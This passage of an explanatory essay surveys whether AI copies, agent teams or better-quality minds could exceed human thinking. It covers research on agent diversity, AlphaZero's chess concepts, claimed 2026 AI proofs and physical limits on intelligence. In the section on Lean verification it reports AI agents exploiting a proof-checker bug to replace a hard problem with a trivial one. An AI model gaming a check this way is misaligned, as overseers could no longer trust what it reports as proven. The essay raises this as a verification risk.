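Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings had been independent.

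Language models also give similar responses to questions that have no right answer. According to Wenger and Kenett (quoted by Kim, Garg and colleagues), models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than people's. Other researchers found that code written by a single model varied less than the code in its training data, and that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness didn't solve this. A company that asks a thousand copies for ideas may therefore get far fewer than a thousand different ones.

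For some questions, adding models makes no difference. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 problems out of about 12,000, and that on some of these they all chose the same wrong answer. Newer models would no doubt solve many of the 160, but that improvement would come from using better models rather than more of them.

Letting copies talk to each other can make their answers even more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave three sets of questions to teams of up to 30 copies of a small open model. The copies first answered alone, then revised their answers twice after seeing either the others' answers or only their own. Even in a very large team, the answers of copies that debated would be only about as varied as those of 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, debate raised the team's accuracy by 16 percentage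 points, while having each copy review its own answers raised it by 18. The improvement seems to have come from taking a second look rather than from learning from other copies.

Low variety isn't always a bad sign, because a team whose members are all right also gives only one answer. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether members tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, and found a similar ceiling. Most of their tests used small models. The few tests with stronger models showed even less variety.

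### The cost of coordination

Copies working on parts of the same project have to keep each other informed. If every member of a group of *n* talks to every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels of communication, or 45 for ten members, 499,500 for a thousand, and about 500 billion for a million. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Fred Brooks used this formula to help explain why adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later.

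Large organisations avoid most of these channels by having managers. If each manager can direct ten people, a company with a million workers needs 111,111 managers in six layers. Information gets lost on the way up because every manager summarises what the layer below reported. If each layer dropped a tenth of the important details, the person at the top would receive 53% of them.

Copies of an AGI may need fewer layers of management. Genewein and colleagues point out that they could exchange information much faster than people do, and that an AGI running a company might talk to every employee. If one copy could direct 1,000 others, the same million workers would need only two layers and 1,001 managers. With the same loss per layer, 81% of the details would reach the top. The copies would start with the same background knowledge, so they would have less to explain to each other. If they also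 shared goals, the organisation could save much of what companies now spend on bonuses, contracts and checking that people do their jobs.

It may not be this easy. Identical copies can still have conflicting goals. If each wants to maximise its own budget, for example, they are rivals. A central copy also has limited working memory. If each of a million workers sent it a 100-token report, it would have to take in 100 million tokens, and current models already do badly on much shorter inputs. Agents also usually communicate in ordinary text, so they have to leave out much of what they have worked out. Future systems might lose less by exchanging their internal calculations directly.

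### Experiments with teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest controlled test so far. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results without checking them. In the other three, the agents reported to a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or did both. The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Single agents and teams had the same tools and about the same total reasoning.

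Teams did best on financial analysis, where a single agent scored 34.9% on average and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read news about a merger while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings.

A single agent scored 56.8% on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, while every kind of team did worse, scoring between 17.0% and 34.6%. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the actual work, although only the third job was necessary. Messages between the agents then used up reasoning that they needed for the task.

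Across all six sets of tasks, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average, with gains of 80% in some cases and losses of 70% in others. Most teams also offered little or no benefit on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim, Gu and colleagues are cautious about the statistics behind this threshold because they had only six sets of tasks. If the threshold holds, better models would gain less from teamwork on today's tasks, though they could also take on harder ones.

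The researchers counted turns, meaning rounds in which an agent reasons and responds, and fitted a formula for a team of *n* agents:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

Under the formula, doubling a large team would multiply the number of turns by about 3.3. Ten agents would take 157 turns, compared with the 7.2 that a single agent used. A million agents would take about 60 billion, but nobody would organise a million agents like a team of four. The largest teams in the experiments had nine members. One of the two models tested at that size did best with seven, and the other did best with fewer when its agents discussed the task among themselves.

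These results are weaker evidence against the copies argument than they may seem. The experiments kept total reasoning about the same, so each member of a larger team had less. They show when it is better to divide a fixed amount of reasoning among several agents. The owner of a million copies would instead increase the total, and could still give a single copy any task that doesn't split well. The simplest teams also didn't vote on answers or check them, so they don't show what independent attempts could achieve with a good way of choosing among them.

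*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at teams of agents that build web applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose as further agents brought diminishing savings. Total token use rose throughout. The results measure token use, not the quality of the finished software, so a company in a hurry might still have good reason to use more than eight agents.

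### Whether copies can specialise

Genewein and colleagues think that the collective intelligence of human groups depends mainly on working in parallel, which overcomes the limits of each person's time and attention, and on the diversity that comes from specialisation. They note that Einstein could not have come up with general relativity, even with all the right books, if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive. Specialisation also makes people more efficient, which frees resources for still more specialists.

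Specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because developers usually give copies of one general model different instructions. The groups therefore tend to gain from working in parallel. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how much different instructions add in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They used three small open models and had up to 16 agents vote on answers to seven sets of questions. Identical agents scored at most 65.5%, and most of the improvement came from the first four. Telling copies of the same model to play different roles, such as a mathematician or a careful logician, raised the best score only to 66.0%. Mixing the three models raised it to 71.5%, and mixing both models and roles raised it to 76.9%. Two agents with different models and roles scored higher than 16 identical ones.

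The comparison somewhat favours the mixed teams. The score for identical agents is an average over the three models, so a mixed team may have done better partly because it included the strongest of them. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that mixing models helped, but it raised the maximum effective team size only to between 1.8 and 2.9. The benefit is less clear with larger models. When Kim, Gu and colleagues combined stronger and weaker models in teams with a coordinator, the teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. In teams without a coordinator, mixing raised scores by 2 points, mostly because of the stronger model. Mixing models seems to help when they are about equally good, but adding a weak one can make a team worse.

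A group of AGI copies might need specialists less than a group of people does. Someone who trains for ten years as a surgeon can't also become a tax lawyer in that time, but one copy could have the knowledge of both. Dividing the work would then save time without giving the group any knowledge its members lacked. But copies with different experience would stop being identical. One that had worked for a year on a power grid and another that had worked in a hospital might notice different things about the same emergency plan.

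Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question how much a group of near-identical copies, perhaps with different instructions, can gain from working together as specialised people do. Current experiments can't settle this because they give copies of a model that has finished training different roles for a few minutes, while human specialists spend years learning different things. A better test would need systems that keep learning on the job, which current models hardly do.

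## Whether a superintelligence could think what people cannot

A group of AGI copies, however fast and well organised, would still have minds that work about as well as ours, whereas a quality superintelligence would have a better kind of mind. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Speed and numbers are easy to measure, but according to the notes, it is much less obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by a given factor.

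### Animals and missing abilities

Bostrom's book explains the idea by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would almost certainly still not learn algebra, and neither would a million chimpanzees working together. Someone with face blindness may have excellent eyesight and a doctorate in physics, yet fail to recognise her own sister in a photograph. She can often identify people by their voice, hair and clothes, but this is slower and less reliable.

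These examples show that minds can differ in what they can do as well as in how fast they do it. Such differences don't always require much more hardware. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a face-blind person's brain is about as large as anyone else's.

The comparisons only suggest that there is room for a similar step above us. Nobody has met a mind as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. Face-blind people can discover what they are missing by talking to others, but if every human lacked some ability, we would have nobody to compare ourselves with. So our failure to notice a gap is weak evidence that there isn't one. But ordinary reasoning partly makes up for the physicist's missing talent, and with enough time, perhaps it could make up for any other.

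### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that it could. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Thinking is a kind of computation, whether a brain or a machine does it.
2. Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can run every program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. A home computer from the 1980s could run a modern language model if someone attached enough storage, although each word would take ages.
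3. Human thought has crossed a similar threshold. When existing ideas don't explain something, people can invent new ones, criticise them, write them down and teach them to others, whatever the subject.
4. A machine could therefore be faster than people and remember more, but it couldn't have an explanation that would stay closed to them forever. People could also make up much of the difference by using computers themselves.

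This would explain why the comparison with animals is misleading. In Deutsch's view, a chimpanzee can't learn algebra because it can't create explanations at all, whereas people can explain anything, so no subject would be open to a superintelligence but closed to them. He adds that believing in things no human could ever understand, even with unlimited time and help, is like believing in the supernatural. There is some historical support for his view, since students learn quantum mechanics every year even though it is very far from everyday experience.

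The third step is the hardest to defend. People can follow the steps of any program, but they may not understand what it is doing. Someone could carry out a language model's arithmetic by hand and have no idea that the result was a poem. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that people can break any explanation into parts small enough to learn and then see how they fit together. That has worked so far, but we have only tried it on explanations that people found.

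### What fits into a human life

Even if Deutsch is right about what is possible in principle, much of it may be impossible in practice. A language model can need 300 billion operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would take about 9,500 years to do the same calculation.

Bostrom's definition depends on this difference. With unlimited speed, a mathematician could check every possible proof in order of length until one worked, so there would be no quality superintelligence, at least in mathematics. But there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ ways to write 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 50 symbols. A million mathematicians, each thinking a million times faster, would cut the search time by a factor of 10¹², which makes no practical difference. Mathematicians find long proofs by using their ideas to decide which possibilities to ignore. A mind with better ideas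 could find some proofs that people could not find with any realistic increase in speed.

Working memory is another limit. Psychologists often estimate that people can keep about four things in mind at once. Paper stores more, but the reader still has to combine the relevant parts in her head. Experts get around this by treating a large piece of reasoning as one item, as a chess master does with a familiar group of pieces.

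Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much learned concepts help. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude had written out a proof of the theorem in a form a computer can check. The project took 11 days and involved 13 million lines. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take 18 years of full-time work. Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, including a companion paper with Richard Taylor, is about 130 pages long. Mathematicians can read those pages because they have spent years learning the concepts the proof relies on.

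Nobody knows whether every important explanation has a short version like this. The logician Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that some theorems have extremely long proofs in one formal system but short ones in a stronger one. A person could perhaps learn the stronger system and follow the short proof, as Deutsch would expect. But if learning the necessary concepts took 200 years, nobody would live to finish. Deutsch could reply that people will extend their lives or memories, though a person with a greatly enlarged memory might already count as superintelligent in Vinge's broad sense.

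Part of the disagreement arises because Deutsch's argument is mainly about whether people could understand an explanation, while Bostrom's definition also includes finding it. A machine might regularly find ideas that no person would have reached but that people could then learn. It would be a quality superintelligence, and Deutsch would still be right about understanding. They would disagree more deeply about a machine whose ideas remained obscure to people however carefully it explained them.

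### The case for specialised systems

Another objection starts from the claim that people are not general thinkers. Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution made humans very good at the tasks that mattered for survival and poor at most others. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, seems good at chess only because other people are worse. He is not good compared with computers, and programming one to beat him is not particularly difficult. Many animals can also do things that people do badly or not at all, such as finding their way by echoes.

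Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have said that the brain is general in Turing's sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this. They add that even if it were true, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

People could learn only a tiny fraction of the possible rules for answering questions. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question depends on *n* yes-or-no facts. There are 2^*n* combinations of facts, and a rule gives an answer for each, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible rules. Storing an arbitrary one takes 2^*n* bits. If a brain could hold 10¹⁵ bits, it would run out of room at 50 facts, but a machine with a million times as much memory would run out at 70. Almost all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that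 neither people nor machines could learn or would have reason to. The calculation shows that people can't master everything, but it doesn't show that a machine would be much better at the problems we care about.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program has seen a light flash red three times and must guess whether the next flash will be red or green. If every sequence is equally likely, either guess has a 50% chance of being right. Learning works only because real sequences have patterns, and a method does well when it suits the patterns in its problems. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system with limited resources will do better if it concentrates on fewer tasks.

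This is a good argument against a machine that excels at every computable task, but a weaker one against a machine that excels at virtually all human intellectual work. Medicine, law and engineering share much, including language, arithmetic and reasoning about cause and effect, so learning one can help with another. Experiments would have to measure how much a general system loses by covering all three.

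The group proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and to fill gaps where they have no ability. The group would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks. To build it, they recommend internal models of how the world behaves and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data. The proposal is closer to superintelligence than its emphasis on specialisation suggests. If the system could learn any important job in a week, its owner could train one copy as a surgeon, another as an engineer, and so on until the copies together covered nearly everything. The main remaining difference is whether a single system has all the skills at once.

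### The abstraction barrier

Today's language models learn mostly from what people have written, so they might inherit the limits of human thought. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the "abstraction barrier" and credit the idea to Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote their report. Models are very good at absorbing and recombining concepts that people have put into words, but building a new basic concept from raw observations may be a different skill. If models lack that skill, their superhuman results may come only from speed and memory.

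The DeepMind report illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a modern model trains on the usual amount of text, but the science in that text stops before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. It would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. People developed such concepts slowly by observing the world, proposing ideas and testing them.

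The prediction seems right, but it would also be right about people. No scholar of 1650 could have reached general relativity from a library. That took more than 250 years, and physicists needed better telescopes and precise measurements of light. In a fairer test, the model would try to take only the next step, using the evidence available to Newton. It could read Galileo on falling bodies and Kepler on the planets, then try to find one law of gravity for both. Failure would be much more informative, because a person succeeded. The experiment would still be hard to run, since little text survives from the period compared with what a modern model needs, and editors' notes could introduce later ideas.

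Lerchner also makes a stronger claim, that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts without a being that has experiences and can connect symbols to physical reality. If so, even a robot that ran its own experiments might fail to discover them unless it was conscious. Most of the evidence about today's models is irrelevant to this claim, because a model might fail the test about Newton for reasons unrelated to consciousness, such as having read too little or never having been trained to experiment.

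Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways AI could advance despite the barrier. Groups of AGI copies might far exceed human abilities even if no single copy did, although shared errors and blind spots would limit this. Developers might also address the barrier directly by having systems learn from interacting with the world instead of from text. New scientific concepts would then need physical tests, so progress might slow to the pace of experiments. Genewein and colleagues find it implausible that AI would stall exactly at the human level, but they accept that the barrier gives the idea some support.

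### A move in Go and lessons from chess

The best-known example of an apparently inhuman idea comes from AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where experts would not normally have considered playing. It won that game and took the match 4–1. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that the move completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

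AlphaGo first learned from human games, then improved by playing against itself, and during a game it also searched through possible continuations. Its developers said that the part trained on human moves gave a person about a one in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. AlphaGo chose the move anyway, based on its search and what it had learned from playing itself. Besides checking many moves, it had to judge well which positions were promising. But we can't tell from one move whether it had a new concept or just a better estimate. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely, so people could also play moves that it didn't anticipate.

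Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts more systematically in AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They distinguish three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't yet have. They set out to find examples of the last two and teach them to people.

They looked for concepts in the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network. At each step *t* of a line of play, the network represents the position as a long list of numbers. Call this list *z*⁺(*t*) for the line that AlphaZero prefers and *z*⁻(*t*) for a worse alternative. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v* such that

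*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Many lists satisfy this, so they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This keeps most of the weights at zero and makes it more likely that *v* captures a single idea. If AlphaZero preferred the line because it gained space, for example, *v* should give higher scores to positions with more space.

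The method produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues used three filters:

- They started only from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in training.
- They tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and then apply it to new positions. It learned more from these examples than from random positions, but this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
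- They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Four leading grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

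| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

With four puzzles per concept, these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 afterwards. The improvement is encouraging, but only four people took part, no control group practised on ordinary puzzles, and the second set may have been easier.

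One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance slightly weakened the position around Black's king, which made it possible to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The grandmaster at first missed AlphaZero's plan in all four puzzles on this concept, but then found it in two of four new ones.

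Another grandmaster didn't learn a concept about valuing space above material. This player found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson, but in a later puzzle rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero judged that Black's rook would end up badly placed. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn rules such as getting the king to safety early, and that AlphaZero is freer to ignore them.

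The study gives limited support to the idea of a better kind of thought. The weaker network and the grandmasters could learn something from AlphaZero's examples, so AlphaZero did more than search further. Its ideas mostly combined familiar concepts, such as space and safety, in unfamiliar ways. The result also gives Deutsch some support, because people learned what the machine had found. But the researchers had deliberately discarded whatever their weaker network couldn't learn. If AlphaZero had ideas that no grandmaster could grasp, this method would probably have missed them.

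AlphaZero also shows that a system can form useful concepts without human examples, so the abstraction barrier doesn't apply to every kind of AI. But chess made this much easier, because people had already defined the pieces and rules, and a computer could simulate millions of games perfectly. A physicist studying an unfamiliar phenomenon may first have to work out what the basic objects are, which AlphaZero never had to do.

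### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a better test than chess because mathematicians can introduce new concepts, but claims of AI breakthroughs in mathematics can also be false alarms. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had done a useful literature search, finding solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the list had missed.

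The claims of autumn 2026 are much harder to explain that way. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own disproof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies all of them. With *n* variables, there are 2^*n* choices. Better algorithms avoid trying them all, but under the hypothesis, there is a constant *c* above zero such that the worst cases take at least about 2^(*cn*) steps with any algorithm.

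OpenAI's algorithm supposedly takes fewer steps than that for any such *c*, once *n* is large enough. As an illustration, if the number of steps grew like 2^√*n*, a problem with 100 variables would take about a thousand steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every choice. A problem with 400 variables would take about a million. The real algorithm may be far slower than this, and *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) says the result won't speed up computers.

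Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than its paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the three warned against treating their involvement as certification. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the results as claims.

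A Lean check is strong evidence, but only for the statement that someone typed in. If that statement differs from the one in the paper, a correct formal proof can establish the wrong thing. The proof checker can also have bugs. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents did the same. Independent checkers and people who read the formal statement reduce both risks.

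On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. Mathematicians know a shortcut for computing determinants, and the conjecture implies that permanents have no comparable one. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed external checks by three independently written programs. But Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by NDTV, says that no human mathematician has checked the proof.

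In October, OpenAI also said that its models had proved a conjecture about how waves spread out and had shown that certain theories in quantum physics are mathematically sound. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI had publicly released the material on waves but not yet the full physics proof. In November, OpenAI said that it had found the best possible rate for multiplying large tables of numbers and a faster version of the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals.

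The most famous claim is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found it with Claude. The blogger thezvi says in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof. A published account of what they checked would be better evidence than one commentator's report.

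| Claim | Announced by | Formal check | Review by mathematicians or physicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI and Anthropic | Lean versions of both proofs | Organised, with no verdict by early December |
| Wave conjecture in all dimensions | OpenAI | Not reported | Open to everyone, no verdict reported |
| Certain quantum field theories exist | OpenAI | Not reported | Planned, under the physicist David Gross |
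| VP ≠ VNP | OpenAI and Anthropic | Lean versions of both; three external checkers for Anthropic's | None documented |
| Multiplying tables of numbers; faster Fourier transform | OpenAI | Main claims in Lean | None documented |
| The Riemann Hypothesis is true | Alpöge, working with Claude | Verified in Lean, according to thezvi | Not reported separately |

A large computation can settle a question without any new idea. In 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and 14 months later other researchers had shown that no shorter one existed. According to Eurasia Review, the calculation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. People understand the method, but nobody could have carried it out by hand.

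If the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is correct, its algorithm must avoid so much work by using some structure in the problem that others had missed. It would also go against the field's expectations. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Still, the idea was not unthinkable for people. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Williams had long doubted the hypothesis and felt vindicated.

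We can't tell from the finished proof how the model found a new idea in it. The model might have seen early on why the approach would work, or it might have tried a million approaches and kept the one that passed. Impagliazzo said he would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it. The reviewers asked OpenAI for all its raw data, and the company agreed to publish it, so outsiders may be able to count the failed attempts. It would also help to know how many other problems the model tried. A panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI recommended that AI companies publish how they choose problems.

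Root.cz reports that several of the November results rely on a common framework from the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. The article suggests that AI is starting to create general mathematical tools. An idea that helps with several hard problems looks more like a concept than a lucky find. However, mathematicians had used tensors to study multiplication for decades, so the models may have extended a human approach.

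According to Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work towards the right version of the full problem. Claude then went far ahead of him. To adapt an argument of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, it proposed a chain of standard operations called theta lifts, and Alpöge thought the length it chose for the chain would astonish other mathematicians. The ingredients were human, as they mostly were in AlphaZero's chess, but an expert on the problem had not found this combination. Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify the proof, perhaps very soon. If they do, this will be another case of people learning to understand something a machine found first.

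## What greater intelligence could and could not achieve

Proving a theorem takes little besides thought and computing time. Most other goals also require materials, money, permission or other people's help, so a system could be better than people at every mental task and still get very little done. Bostrom's definition covers only cognitive performance, not the power to change the world. A superintelligence would have no such power if it ran on a computer with no network connection and nobody read its output. Power also doesn't require great intelligence, since even an unintelligent head of state can start a war. Intelligence often leads to power, because a clever system may find ways to earn money or persuade people, but how much it helps depends on what else the goal requires.

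### Six limits

Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list six kinds of limit.

Physics sets one limit. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a superintelligence on Earth couldn't steer a rover there around a rock that had just rolled into its path. A mind spread over data centres on opposite sides of the Earth would also face delays, because light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, and a 3-gigahertz processor goes through 200 million cycles in that time. Computation also requires a minimum amount of energy. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's AI chips use roughly 10⁻¹² joules per arithmetic operation. Each operation erases many bits, but chips could still become much more efficient before reaching this limit.

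Some experiments have to run in real time. To find out whether a new hip implant will last 20 years, engineers can put it in a machine that takes one step a second without stopping. If a patient takes a million steps a year on that leg, the machine gets through 20 years of walking in about 230 days. But this test doesn't show how the living bone around the implant will change. A superintelligence might simulate the bone, though it would need long records from patients with similar implants to check the simulation.

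Physical work takes energy and time as well as a plan. Melting a tonne of scrap steel takes at least about 370 kilowatt-hours, and good electric furnaces already use only about twice that or less. A better furnace could therefore save at most about half the energy, although a superintelligence might find a different material to replace steel.

A system also can't deduce what its evidence doesn't contain. Weather forecasts illustrate this well because small errors in them grow. Suppose that the error doubles every day and a half, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*. If the error starts at *e*₀, the forecast is useful for

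*t* = 1.5 × log₂(*E*/*e*₀) days.

Measuring ten times more precisely adds 1.5 × log₂ 10, or about 5 days, however good the measurements already were.

| Starting error as a share of the largest useful error | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 days |
| 0.1% | 15 days |
| 0.01% | 20 days |
| One millionth | 30 days |

Forecasting the weather on a particular day 100 days ahead would require knowing the starting state of the atmosphere to within about one part in 10²⁰. A perfect mathematician using today's instruments would still start with today's measurement errors. The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as single clouds double within hours, so each gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. Greater intelligence could still improve the forecasting model, choose better places for the instruments, or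 predict averages over a season.

Computational complexity is a limit on problems whose answers are easy to check but may take impossibly long to find. A common type of encryption uses a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need around 10 trillion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, so a superintelligence might find one. It might also trick an employee into revealing the key. Genewein and colleagues note that limits of this kind often apply only to the worst cases, and that approximate solutions to practical problems can take far less computation.

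Finally, logic rules out a few things completely. Turing proved, for example, that no test can determine for every program whether it will run forever. Suppose someone had such a test, called Checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs Checker on the program's own code, stops if the answer is "runs forever", and runs forever if the answer is "stops". Checker would be wrong about this program either way. A superintelligence therefore couldn't build such a test either, but it could determine whether many individual programs will run forever, as engineers already do for some aircraft software.

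None of this settles whether a particular feat is possible. Genewein and colleagues stress this, citing "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain, and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times as examples. No known law of physics makes people die by 120, and some bowhead whales live for more than 200 years. The six limits don't rule out a treatment that stops ageing, but they don't show that anyone could find one or test it without waiting decades. Missing information may be a bigger obstacle to restoring biodiversity. If nobody preserved any DNA from an extinct species, the instructions for rebuilding it may be gone.

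### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested a more practical approach, which was to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence in each field. Economists use the term "marginal return to labour" for the extra output that, for example, a farm would get from one more worker. Amodei similarly asked how much more people would achieve with more intelligence, and what else would then hold them back. He compared this to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes.

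Besides physical laws and chaotic systems, Amodei named three limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the supply of data, and people, who pass laws, distrust new technology and have to volunteer for medical trials. Data is scarce in particle physics, for example. Researchers already have many ingenious theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them, so a cleverer physicist might only add more theories.

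Drug development shows how the benefits of greater intelligence can reach a limit. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually wins approval, so testing 100 candidates yields about 10 new drugs. A system twice as good at choosing candidates would raise that to 20, and a perfect one to 100. Beyond that, more intelligence would help only if it increased the number of trials, which also require patients, hospitals and money. This limit applies to the number of new drugs, unlike Amdahl's law, which limits how quickly each one can arrive.

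A recent example comes from Kalshi, an American market where people bet on future events. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. Repeating that growth would have taken him past $100 billion, but he had run out of other people's mistakes to profit from. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that he called repeating it impossible because his AI had already taken the easy money and others with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

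Amodei expected AI to run into many of these bottlenecks at first and later find ways around some of them, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace part of a trial. Mathematics has few such bottlenecks, so its rapid progress in autumn 2026 may be a poor guide to how fast other fields would move.

### Power and control

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who worry about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People have much the same brains as they did ten thousand years ago, but they are vastly more powerful because they have accumulated tools, knowledge and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and deny that it is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using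 AI.

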